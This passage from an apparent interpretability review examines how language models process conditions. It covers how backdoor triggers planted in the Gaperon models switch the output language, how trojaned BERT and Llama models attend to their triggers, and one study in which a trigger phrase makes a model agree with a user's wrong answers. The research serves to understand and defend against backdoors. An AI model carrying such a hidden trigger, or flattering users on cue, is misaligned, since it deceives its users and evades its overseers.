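Lasnier and colleagues took 1,000 English passages from after the models' training cutoff and cut each one off after 20 to 100 words. They then added either the real trigger or one of ten invented Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word. They measured the log probability of the passage's next word, translated into French or German.

To find where the trigger becomes recognisable, Lasnier and colleagues copied the residual stream at one layer and one trigger token from the real run into the fake one. The range mentioned earlier, 7.5 to 25 percent of the model's depth, comes from this experiment. The representation usually formed at the trigger's last token. In the 24B model it still formed within the first four to seven layers, although that model is deeper than the 8B one. They therefore suggest that recognition depends on the number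 of layers rather than on relative depth, a question the five-rule experiments left open.

The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception. Its representation first formed at a token in the middle of the phrase and reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16. The range of 7.5 to 25 percent therefore describes the depth at which the model recognises the phrase, and the result can reach the last token in a later layer.

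In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the attention heads involved. For each head, they averaged its output over all prompts with the real trigger and inserted this average into the runs with fake triggers. The ten heads with the largest effects are the "trigger heads". They found ten "language heads" in the same way, but instead of using triggers, they compared French and English passages followed by the same French continuation.

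They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of ten share $X$ heads, the index is

$$J = \frac{X}{20-X}.$$

In the three models, the ten trigger heads and ten language heads had three to six heads in common, an index of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. This baseline is somewhat too low, because the 8B trigger heads lie mostly in the upper third of the network, where any head that affects the output language is likely to be. Two random sets of ten from that third would still share only about 0.3 heads on average.

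The overlap suggests that the trigger works through the heads the model normally uses to select its output language. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, relied on many of the same heads, so the triggers did not create those heads. The two triggers also shared more heads in larger models, with an index of 0.18 at 1B, 0.33 at 8B and 0.43 at 24B.

It is less clear how much the switch depends on the shared heads. Removing them made the models much worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think these models have redundant ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it. If so, the trigger may work without the shared heads.

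These heads also sit far above the layers where the trigger becomes recognisable, which reflects the first section's distinction between where a model reads a condition and where it turns the condition into an answer. Patching single heads locates the answering step more easily than the reading step, because reading the trigger is spread over many heads.

### The French trigger in the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues traced the effect of the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model. At the trigger's last token, they took the average logit of a set of French tokens and subtracted that of a set of English tokens. The median difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They then replaced the embeddings of the nine trigger tokens with random noise, restored the original stream at the final position in one layer, and measured what share of the lost difference came back.

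The share rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5, counting from 0. When the researchers instead restored all nine positions, they recovered nearly everything from layer 0 on, so the information was in the trigger tokens from the start. These results are the evidence for the earlier statement that the information reaches the final position in layers 3 to 7.

Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the most important one restored only about 3 percent of the difference, and the top ten together restored 20 to 25 percent. Average attention from the final position to single trigger tokens peaked at 0.10 to 0.12. A map of average attention would therefore show a modest peak at the trigger phrase, even though the phrase almost always changes the output language.

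Shuffling the nine tokens removed the peak and the effects of single heads, and only 12 percent of the shuffled prompts favoured French, compared with 98 percent of the triggered ones. Reordering the three words mattered much less. Four of the five other orders still worked at least 96 percent of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70 percent of the time, so the model learned a broader condition than the phrase in its training data. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first combine tokens into words and then add up the words, since a sum does not depend on order.

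The layer where reading begins depends on what replaces the trigger. Random noise often made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code, so the researchers repeated the main tests with the trigger replaced by common English words. Restoring the final position at layer 3 brought back 1 percent of the difference with noise and 47 percent with ordinary words. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed closely. The result with ordinary words fits better with Lasnier and colleagues, who used fake phrases and found that the 8B model's trigger representation forms within the first four layers.

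### The middle layers and the last one

The trigger's effect is hard to detect after it reaches the final position. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each layer to distinguish French from English text. The classifiers recognised ordinary French at every layer, but in layers 17 to 26 they labelled the triggered prompts as English. The label returned firmly to French only at the last layer. The feed-forward network in that layer accounted for about 62 percent of the trigger's effect, far more than any other component.

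The researchers describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the model's direction for French, meaning it has no component along that direction. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the classifiers miss the signal. When the researchers calculated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, the pairs disagreed in most of these layers, so there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. The classifiers also learned from only 30 pairs, and because the stream has 4,096 dimensions, many different classifiers would separate so few examples perfectly.

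Another, simpler explanation may be that the classifiers, which were trained on sentences in one language, detect the language of the text so far. At the end of a triggered prompt, that text is in English and only the next word should be French. An English text followed by a request to translate it into French would be a useful control. If the classifiers also labelled that prompt as English until the last layer, the trigger's path would not be unusual.

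The account of early reading followed by quiet transport also doesn't fully explain layer 17. Attention in this layer contributed about 22 percent of the effect on average, but this varied widely between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues also found that head 26 in this layer was among the most important heads for both triggers. When Kulumba and colleagues set the keys and values of the trigger tokens to zero in selected layers, layers 0 and 17 mattered most. But removing the attention output of layer 17, or of single heads there, did not reduce the switch enough to explain the layer's role.

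Setting a trigger token's key and value to zero differs from blocking attention to it. A zero key gives a score of 0 before the softmax, whereas blocking gives minus infinity, so the token still receives some attention weight but adds nothing to the attention output. The intervention also affects every position that attends to the trigger, including the other trigger tokens. The effect at layer 0 could therefore occur because the trigger tokens can no longer combine into words, rather than because the final position no longer gets information from them directly.

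### The final position is part of the trigger

In all of these prompts, the trigger comes last, so the final position is the trigger's ninth and last token. That token's embedding already holds part of the condition, and the rest is at most eight tokens away. Some of the measured attention to the trigger is this token attending to itself. In "This person is named Bob and works as a", by contrast, the final position contains no information about Bob until attention moves it there.

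The processing in layers 3 to 7 is therefore closer to recognising a long name at its last token than to looking back for a condition. If several English words stood between the trigger and the switch, the model would need another step to carry the result to the end of the prompt, possibly in a later layer. The Gaperon results show that a large model can recognise a nine-token condition in early layers, but they provide little evidence about the layer at which that information would reach a distant position.

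The trigger's ninth and last token is at the final position, which weakens one of the causal tests. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the stream at that position with a corrupted one, one layer at a time, and found that this removed nearly all of the effect in every layer. They conclude that the signal has no parallel route through other positions. In the last layer, the result is unavoidable, because the model computes its prediction from this position alone. In earlier layers, later attention could in principle recover the trigger from the other eight tokens. But the corrupted stream also lacks the ninth token, so the heads that normally respond to the complete phrase may not detect it. The researchers could corrupt the final position and leave the phrase intact by adding a neutral word after the trigger.

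### Features that detect and features that control

Corrupting the whole stream at the final position also damages the model's ordinary output. Antoun and colleagues therefore looked for smaller parts of it, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and most features have strength $h_j = 0$ on any given token. The dictionaries for the 8B model had 32,768 or 131,072 features, and the researchers aimed for one or five active features at a time during training. They trained separate autoencoders on the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward network and the residual stream.

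They measured how well each feature detects the trigger with F1, which combines recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active) and precision (the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts). The controls were ordinary pretraining documents and translation requests, because a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French is not specific to the trigger.

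To test control, they set up to ten of the best detectors to zero on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched. They also added single features to prompts without a trigger, to see whether the model switched anyway. Each test used 100 prompts. The best results at layer 15 of the 8B model were:

| Trigger | Where the features come from | Best F1 | Switches without the trigger when a feature is added | Fall in switching when features are removed |
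|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Features from all three places could detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only those from the residual stream gave substantial control over the switch. They could both cause and prevent it for French, but only prevent it for German. Figures in the same table row can come from different autoencoders, but the best autoencoder for French performed well on all three measures. Removing its features lowered the share of French answers from 82 to 3 percent.

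Attention may still play a part in the switch despite the failure of the attention features. Antoun and colleagues compared the three places in the 8B model only at layers 15 and 26, where most of the trigger's information is already in the residual stream. Removing what one later attention block adds leaves that information in place. A fairer test would remove attention features from several layers between 3 and 7 at once, since the work there is spread over many heads. Still, the result shows that measuring attention to find a trigger can mislead, because a component can respond perfectly to the condition and have almost no influence on the answer.

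Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference between the languages to the models' training data, less than 1 percent of which was German. This explanation is incomplete, because they also found that an autoencoder trained without triggers contained a feature at layer 15 that switched the model to German on 93 percent of ordinary prompts. The 8B model can therefore be switched to German at this layer, but not through the features that detect the German trigger.

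Alternatively, those features may represent the presence of a trigger rather than a particular language. In the best French autoencoder, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers. The controls contained neither phrase, so a feature that responds to both could score almost perfectly on each. Adding a general signal to switch languages might then produce French by default, because French is these models' strongest language after English. The published results do not show which feature caused the switch to French, so this remains a guess. The two triggers shared strong detectors in 13 of the 27 layers where they could be compared in the 8B model, and in none of the 10 in the 1B model.

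After the last layer, the trigger is no longer distinct from ordinary French. The best French feature there was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but only 19 percent of its activations came from them, for an F1 of 0.32. Removing the selected features did not reduce the switch to French. This fits the earlier finding that the last feed-forward network turns the signal into French. The autoencoders for the 24B model did not train reliably, so these results cover only the two smaller models.

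### Attention in models fine-tuned on triggers

Studies of fine-tuned models have more often found changes in late layers. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention differed in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that this comparison doesn't separate the trigger's effect from the other changes caused by training on the poisoned data. They avoid this problem by comparing two prompts within one model.

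The comparison proposed at the end of the previous section, which tests both models with and without the trigger, would also avoid this problem. Even then, a difference in late layers would not show that the model reads the trigger there, because once information about the trigger reaches the final position, that position's queries may change in every later layer.

Older measurements on BERT show how unevenly attention to a trigger can be distributed. BERT is a transformer without a causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole text. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, with a trigger that changes the label, and measured the average attention that a token receives from all positions:

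| Attention to | Clean model, all heads | Triggered model, all heads | Clean model, top 1% of heads | Triggered model, top 1% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens in the same text | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The average over all heads is close to Gaperon's peak of 0.10 to 0.12, but the top 1 percent of heads, only one or two in a model of this size, put nearly all of their attention on the trigger. Choosing the top heads raises the number in any model, so the 0.890 should be compared with the clean model's 0.210. In Gaperon, no single head was responsible for much of the effect. A one-word trigger may be easier for one head to detect than a nine-token phrase.

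Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, looked at attention heads in which many positions attend most to the same token. When they added the trigger, this shared focus often moved to it. This happened in at least one head that had focused on an emotional word, such as "brilliant", in 79 percent of the triggered models for film reviews and 10 percent of the clean models. Most of the heads whose focus moved were in the last three of 12 layers.

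Lyu also removed these heads. Accuracy on reviews with the trigger rose by 31 percentage points, so the heads contributed to the wrong labels. But the trigger had changed the label in about 97 percent of reviews, which means much of its effect must have come through other parts of the model. The intervention removed part of the residual connection around each head as well, which makes it more drastic than blocking attention.

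Longer triggers are harder to find by looking for one token with a high attention weight. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, note that a trigger the length of a sentence spreads attention over many tokens. In a fine-tuned Llama 2, they instead measured how similar pairs of heads were in their attention from the generated text to the prompt. For one kind of trigger, the most similar 1 percent of pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.915 on ordinary prompts and above 0.992 on triggered ones. Two other kinds gave similar results. This measure doesn't require knowing where the trigger is, but it cannot show whether the heads are similar because they attend to the trigger or to something else, such as an attention sink. In a chat model examined in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*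 (2026), punctuation and the fixed tokens of the chat format received much of the attention with or without the trigger.

Fine-tuned triggers can depend on early layers rather than late ones. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained models to agree with a user's wrong answer when a short phrase comes before the question. In a 32-layer model, no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for this behaviour, but the first eight layers together were. Khilar notes that Lasnier and colleagues found the same range in Gaperon, and concludes that the model processes the trigger early and redundantly.

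Here the whole question comes between the trigger and the final position, as in the five-rule models, where the final position also relied on early attention to a separate condition token. The result therefore extends the evidence for early processing to a distant trigger. It does not show when information about the trigger reaches the final position, because the early layers may only detect the phrase at its own position, with the transfer happening in later layers. Blocking attention from the final position to the phrase, first in the early layers and then in the later ones, would distinguish detection from transfer.

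## Rules stated in the prompt and the middle layers of large models

In Khilar's models, a whole question separated the trigger from the final position, and it remained unclear in which layer the information crossed that distance. Studies of rules stated in the prompt examine this step more directly, showing in which layers the final position receives the information and from which token. Most of them use large models that were not fine-tuned on the rule. The prompt contains the rule or the numbers to combine, and the model processes them with abilities from its general training.

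### A logic puzzle in Gemma-2-9B

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave language models puzzles with two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false, D is true. The prompt starts with a few solved examples, then presents the puzzle, asks for the truth value of C and ends with "Answer:". The examples lead the model to reply with a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". The researchers studied how the model predicts that first letter. To choose "A", the model must find the rule about C, look up the facts and pick the one that determines whether C is true.

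They compared this prompt with one that asks about E, where the proof should start with "D". Copying the outputs of single heads between the two runs showed which heads change the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, these heads fall into four groups. The table shows one head from each, with layers counted from 0:

| Step | Layer | Attention from | Attention to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
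| Find the rule | 19 | "C" in the question | "C" at the end of its rule | Over 85% |
| Move the result | 23 | Final colon | "C" in the question | About 50% |
| Look up the facts | 26 | Final colon | The correct fact | About 60% |
| Pick the answer | 30 | Final colon | "A" | About 80% |

The shares leave out attention to the solved examples, so the raw weights can be much lower.

The final position thus gets the rule mainly through the letter in the question, which a map of its direct attention to the rule would miss. The map could also suggest the wrong layer. The heads that pick the answer attend to the letter "A" in the rule as well as in the facts, so the map would show strong weight on the rule around layer 30, long after the model has found it. In Mistral-7B, one of the heads that find the rule also attends to it directly from the final colon, though less consistently.

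The first section described a head that attends to every name equally but carries a different vector for each, and the head in layer 23 is a real example. Patching its values changed the answer, while patching its queries or keys had little effect.

Hong and colleagues tested whether these heads are enough by letting 13 of them run normally and freezing all other heads to their outputs for the other question. On a scale where 1 is the model's normal preference for the right answer and −1 is its preference with every head frozen, the 13 heads scored 0.94. The score fell to −0.97 without the heads that find the rule, −0.40 without those that move the result, 0.17 without those that look up the facts, and −1.11 without those that pick the answer.

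Mistral-7B has the same four groups of heads, in layers 9 to 19 of its 32 layers. Gemma-2-27B has them too, along with heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Some of Gemma's fact heads also affect the output directly instead of working through the heads that pick the answer.

The researchers call the models' reasoning "lazy" because the main heads become active only once the question appears. The main experiment could hardly have found anything else, because the two prompts are identical up to the letter in the question. The causal mask therefore makes every earlier vector identical too, and patching cannot detect work the model does before that point. A second experiment gives better support. When the researchers changed the truth values of A and B, the keys of several fact heads in the facts section affected the answer, so the model still looks up the facts from the final position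 at a late stage.

### Tokens that pass the condition on

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, tested such a relay by blocking it. They asked models that process images and text whether a request is safe, using pairs that differ in one word. With a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, for example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. They measured the difference between the two verdicts in logits and how much of it remained after they blocked attention in several neighbouring layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the results were:

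| Blocked attention | Share of the difference that remained |
|---|---|
| Final token to the changed word | At least 92% |
| All later tokens to the changed word | 55–70% |
| Final token to the text after the word | 18–51% |
| Final token to both | 12–20% |

Blocking the direct link in all layers at once also left at least 92 percent, because the text in between passes on the word's effect. The last row shows that the direct link contributes a little once this relay is gone. In the five-rule models, by contrast, blocking the direct link in layer 1 alone caused clear damage.

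Patching located the same relay. The changed word carried the verdict in the early layers, and the text after it carried the verdict in the middle layers. Patching the final token recovered only 1 to 3 percent of the verdict before what Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues call the handoff layer, and 91 to 96 percent from that layer on. The handoff layer was layer 45 of 64 in Qwen, 19 of 28 in InternVL and 26 of 48 in Gemma.

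A failure at the relay can also produce a wrong answer. In a second set of pairs, the request stayed the same and a small region of the image changed. The models judged 78 unsafe images as safe, but in 61 of these cases they correctly answered a direct question about the hazard. In such cases, the text after the image attended less to the changed region. The researchers then multiplied this text's attention by 32 for the image tokens that would push it most towards "unsafe". This corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, but the same change in later layers corrected only one. The number of pairs with both verdicts right rose from 66 to 93 out of 180, so the change did not simply make the models more likely to answer "unsafe". Dangal and Shakya gained little by raising attention to all function tokens in every layer. Raising it for a few relevant tokens, at the positions and layers where the model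 passes the condition on, evidently works better.

In logic puzzles, the relay often consists of tokens that end a phrase. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where "¬" means "not". They changed one truth value and patched the residual stream token by token. In Qwen3-8B, patching had an effect mostly at the truth value in early layers, at the last token of the formula in middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. Patching the variables and operators in between had almost no effect.

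The formula's last token can serve this purpose only if the facts come first. When Chen and colleagues put the formula before the facts, the causal mask kept the changed fact from reaching the formula. The truth value still dominated the early layers, and the end of the prompt still dominated the late ones.

On harder problems, patching the truth values still had an effect in late layers. Across models and prompt orders, the average correlation between a rule's difficulty and this late effect was 0.45. The models seem to return to the facts when they have not yet extracted everything they need. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3 than for the other two families. The researchers kept only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions, which was about 75 percent for Qwen3 and 35 to 40 percent for Llama-3.1 and Mistral. A model that guessed on each version independently would get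 both right a quarter of the time, so the smaller sets probably include many lucky guesses.

### Punctuation

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, asked whether full stops and question marks carry enough information to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Accuracy was near chance at first, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on this type of question to teach them the task. Each prompt still supplied its own rules.

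Two experiments changed one layer at a time. The first set the vectors of all tokens except the punctuation to zero, to test whether the punctuation was sufficient in that layer. The second set only the punctuation vectors to zero, to test whether they were necessary. Punctuation was both sufficient and necessary in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of DeepSeek's 24, and in none of Gemma's. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three late layers but never necessary there, so other tokens must have held the same information.

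The question mark alone was enough in GPT-2's layers 7 to 11, counted from 0. It stands at or near the end of the prompt, so by those layers the model may simply be preparing its answer there. The full stops are better evidence of a relay, because GPT-2 needed them in layers 0 to 4, although they were not sufficient there.

A swap experiment in the preprint *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) supports this. The researchers replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In GPT-2, this worked best at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the success rate jumped from just over 20 percent to about 60 percent at the same layer and then fell back. Swapping the whole sentence without its full stop worked in the early layers and stopped working at about the layer where swapping the full stop became effective.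 In Gemma, swapping the full stop had a negligible effect.

One result suggests that zeroing whole vectors distorts what the model does. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark was sufficient when every other token was zeroed. But accuracy was low when the researchers zeroed only the full stops, even though the model then had strictly more information. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the other tokens dilute the question mark. The swap, like other patching, is less prone to this problem.

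The differences between these models mean that nobody can assume a condition's information will be at the next full stop.

### Arithmetic in Llama-3-8B

The final position can also collect a prompt's contents directly, and it may still do so late. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the minimum exchange of information between tokens that Llama-3-8B needs to solve sums such as "42 + 20 + 15 =". The model has 32 layers, and its tokenizer represents each number as one token.

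Their first method, context-aware mean ablation, removes what a token has learned about the particular numbers around it. After the first $L$ layers, they replace the vector at position $t$ with its average over many prompts $p$ of the same form that have the same token there:

$$\tilde x_t^{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[x_t^{L}(p)\,\big|\,p_t = \text{the token at position } t\bigr].$$

The average for the "20" in the example covers sums with 20 in the middle and random numbers on either side. It still contains "20" and the fact that 20 is the second number in an addition, but no information about 42 or 15.

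The second method, attention-based peeking, restricts attention in the remaining layers. It works like blocking, except that the researchers specify which links to keep. Every token may attend to itself and to the start marker, an attention sink that the model needs. Only the final token may attend to other tokens, and only in a few chosen layers.

Llama-3-8B could solve sums without exchanging the numbers between tokens in layers 0 to 14, and needed only layers 15 and 16 to move them to the final token. This reduced model solved 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model solved, a measure called faithfulness. Performance collapsed when the transfer started one layer later.

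The reduced model shows what is enough, but the full model might still transfer numbers earlier. So Mamidanna and colleagues also blocked the final token's attention to all tokens except the start marker in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every type of problem, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two types. Layer 13 also mattered for some subtractions, so the two-layer window does not include every layer that matters.

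Within the two layers, 5 of the 64 heads were enough for 95.5 percent accuracy on three-number additions. Three of these heads attended from the final token to the numbers, one to each number. A map of attention to single tokens would identify the route correctly here, provided it showed the heads separately. The logit lens did not show the right answer until around layer 24.

The first 15 layers matter, because the model solved none of the problems when the researchers let each token in those layers attend only to itself and the start marker. The averages work because they include the information that tokens pick up from the form of the prompt. They also include the operation, since every prompt in the average has the same plus and minus signs. If the plus sign counts as the condition that selects addition, the method already supplies this condition, so the result concerns only the numbers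 and cannot show when the condition reaches the final position.

The same reduced model was perfect on "The sum of 3 and 4 is" but solved almost none of the word problems about cookies or the short Python programs, which the full model answered almost perfectly. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand such prompts. Perhaps in ordinary text, as in the logic puzzles, other tokens first collect the numbers and the final position reads from those tokens, a step the reduced model lacks.

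In two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, the transfer had to start earlier and needed more layers. The best compromise was seven layers from layer 9 in Pythia and eight in GPT-J, but the reduced models still kept only 62 and 65 percent of the correct additions.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 and Mamba

In factual recall, the prompt contains only the condition, and the answer comes from the weights. For example, "Beats Music is owned by" names the company but not its owner. Endy and colleagues blocked attention to different parts of such prompts, nine layers at a time, using 672 facts that all the models they compared could recall.

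In GPT-2, the Mamba models, Llama 3 and Mistral, blocking the final position's access to the subject, here "Beats Music", did the most consistent damage in the later middle layers. GPT-2 depended strongly on the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", in very early layers and less and less afterwards, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers.

GPT-2 therefore reads two parts of the same short prompt at very different depths. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that the model first adds facts to the subject's vector, whereas the final position can use the relation immediately.

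### Small models that learn to apply rules

Models trained only on logic puzzles have no spare layers and start solving the puzzle in earlier layers. Hong and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer without feed-forward networks on a longer version of their puzzle, which it solved perfectly. When the question concerned a simple chain of rules without "and" or "or", a linear classifier could identify the start of that chain from the model's activations at the queried letter after layer 2, with over 97 percent accuracy. In layer 3, the final position put more than 90 percent of its attention on that letter and retrieved the result. When the chain contained "and" or "or", the final position put less than 5 percent of its attention on the letter and attended to the rules and facts instead.

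A single direction in the output of layer 2 controlled this choice. Subtracting it on questions about the simple chain made the model give the right first letter for the other chain. Adding it on questions about the other chain moved over 95 percent of the attention to the queried letter, as predicted, but that position did not contain the required answer, and the model gave the wrong letter for the simple chain in more than 90 percent of cases.

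In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) used an even smaller model, with two layers, one head in each and no feed-forward networks. The prompt contains five rules, such as "A>B" and "B>C", and a question about whether one letter follows from another. They trained the model to write out the chain of rules before its answer. To produce "B" after writing "A>", the model uses an induction head like the one in the first section. Layer 1 copies "A" to the position of "B" in the rule, and also to the ">" the model has just written. In layer 2, the query at ">" matches the copy in the rule, and the head copies "B". In this second step, an average of 99.2 percent of the attention went to "B" in the rule, as expected, because its position now also holds the condition. Attention to "A" in the rule was close to zero, even though the match depends entirely on "A".

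Maltoni and Ferrara examined models from the roughly 20 percent of training runs that succeeded within 250 epochs. Without the written steps, even a six-layer model trained on up to 150,000 examples only memorised its training data. A two-layer model did succeed on an earlier version of the dataset, but it had learned to count the different letters in the prompt, because the false examples always contained one more than the true ones. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model applies the stated rules.

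### Why the depth differs

The ranges below run from the start of the first layer involved to the end of the last, so layer 1 of 4 is 0–25 percent. For the image models, the figure is the handoff layer divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Kind of condition | Reading position | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-rule model, 4 layers | One token, rule in the weights | Final position | 0–25% |
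| Gaperon 8B | Nine-token trigger, rule in the weights | End of the trigger, also the final position | 9–25% |
| GPT-2 and Mamba | Subject of a fact, fact in the weights | Final position | Later middle layers |
| GPT-2 small | Sentence in the prompt | Full stop after the sentence | 33–42% |
| Mistral-7B | Rule in the prompt | Letter in the question, then final colon | 38–41%, then 41–44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rule in the prompt | Letter in the question, then final colon | 45–48%, then 55–57% |
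| Llama-3-8B | Numbers in the prompt | Final position | 47–53% |
| Three image models | One word or image region | Later text, then final token | 54–70% for the final token |
| Two-layer logic model | Rule in the prompt | The ">" it has just written | 50–100% |

Part of the spread comes from differences in method. For Gaperon, the figure shows where information about the trigger arrives. For Llama-3-8B, it shows how late the transfer can start, which may be later than when it normally starts. The figures for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B cover single heads and leave out others in the same group.

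The relative depth of the handoff to the final position differs more between model families than between model sizes within a family. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found the handoff at 69 to 72 percent of the depth in Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and at 47 to 54 percent in two sizes of Gemma-3. Lasnier and colleagues, by contrast, thought that recognising a trigger takes a certain number of layers regardless of the model's depth. Both can be true if recognising a phrase takes a few fixed steps, while the handoff comes later in deeper networks.

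The need to combine inputs limits how early a model can apply a rule. A model can match "Alice" in layer 1, but "beyond" makes a request unsafe only in combination with the picture, so some position has to combine the two first. Even a single-token condition isn't always read early, though. The numbers in Llama-3-8B are also single tokens, and the final position doesn't have to read them until the middle of the network. Before that, each number's vector picks up information about the form of the problem, which the later layers evidently need.

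The minimum number of layers also depends on whether the rule is in the weights or the prompt. If training has linked "Alice" to "builder", one layer can be enough, as it was in the one-layer five-rule models. If the prompt states the link, the model must first connect the two parts of the rule and then retrieve the rule to apply it. The two-layer logic model uses one layer for each step. However, factual associations are also in the weights, and models still read the subject of a fact fairly late.

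The five-rule models are tiny, use single-token conditions, store their rules in the weights, and were trained on nothing else. Gemma-2-9B differs in all these respects, so we can't attribute the small models' early attention to the condition to any one of them. A cleaner comparison would use two copies of one large model, one fine-tuned on a rule about Alice and the other given the same rule in its prompt. Blocking attention to "Alice" from the final position, and then from the tokens in between, would show whether the model attends to "Alice" in an earlier layer when the rule is in the weights.
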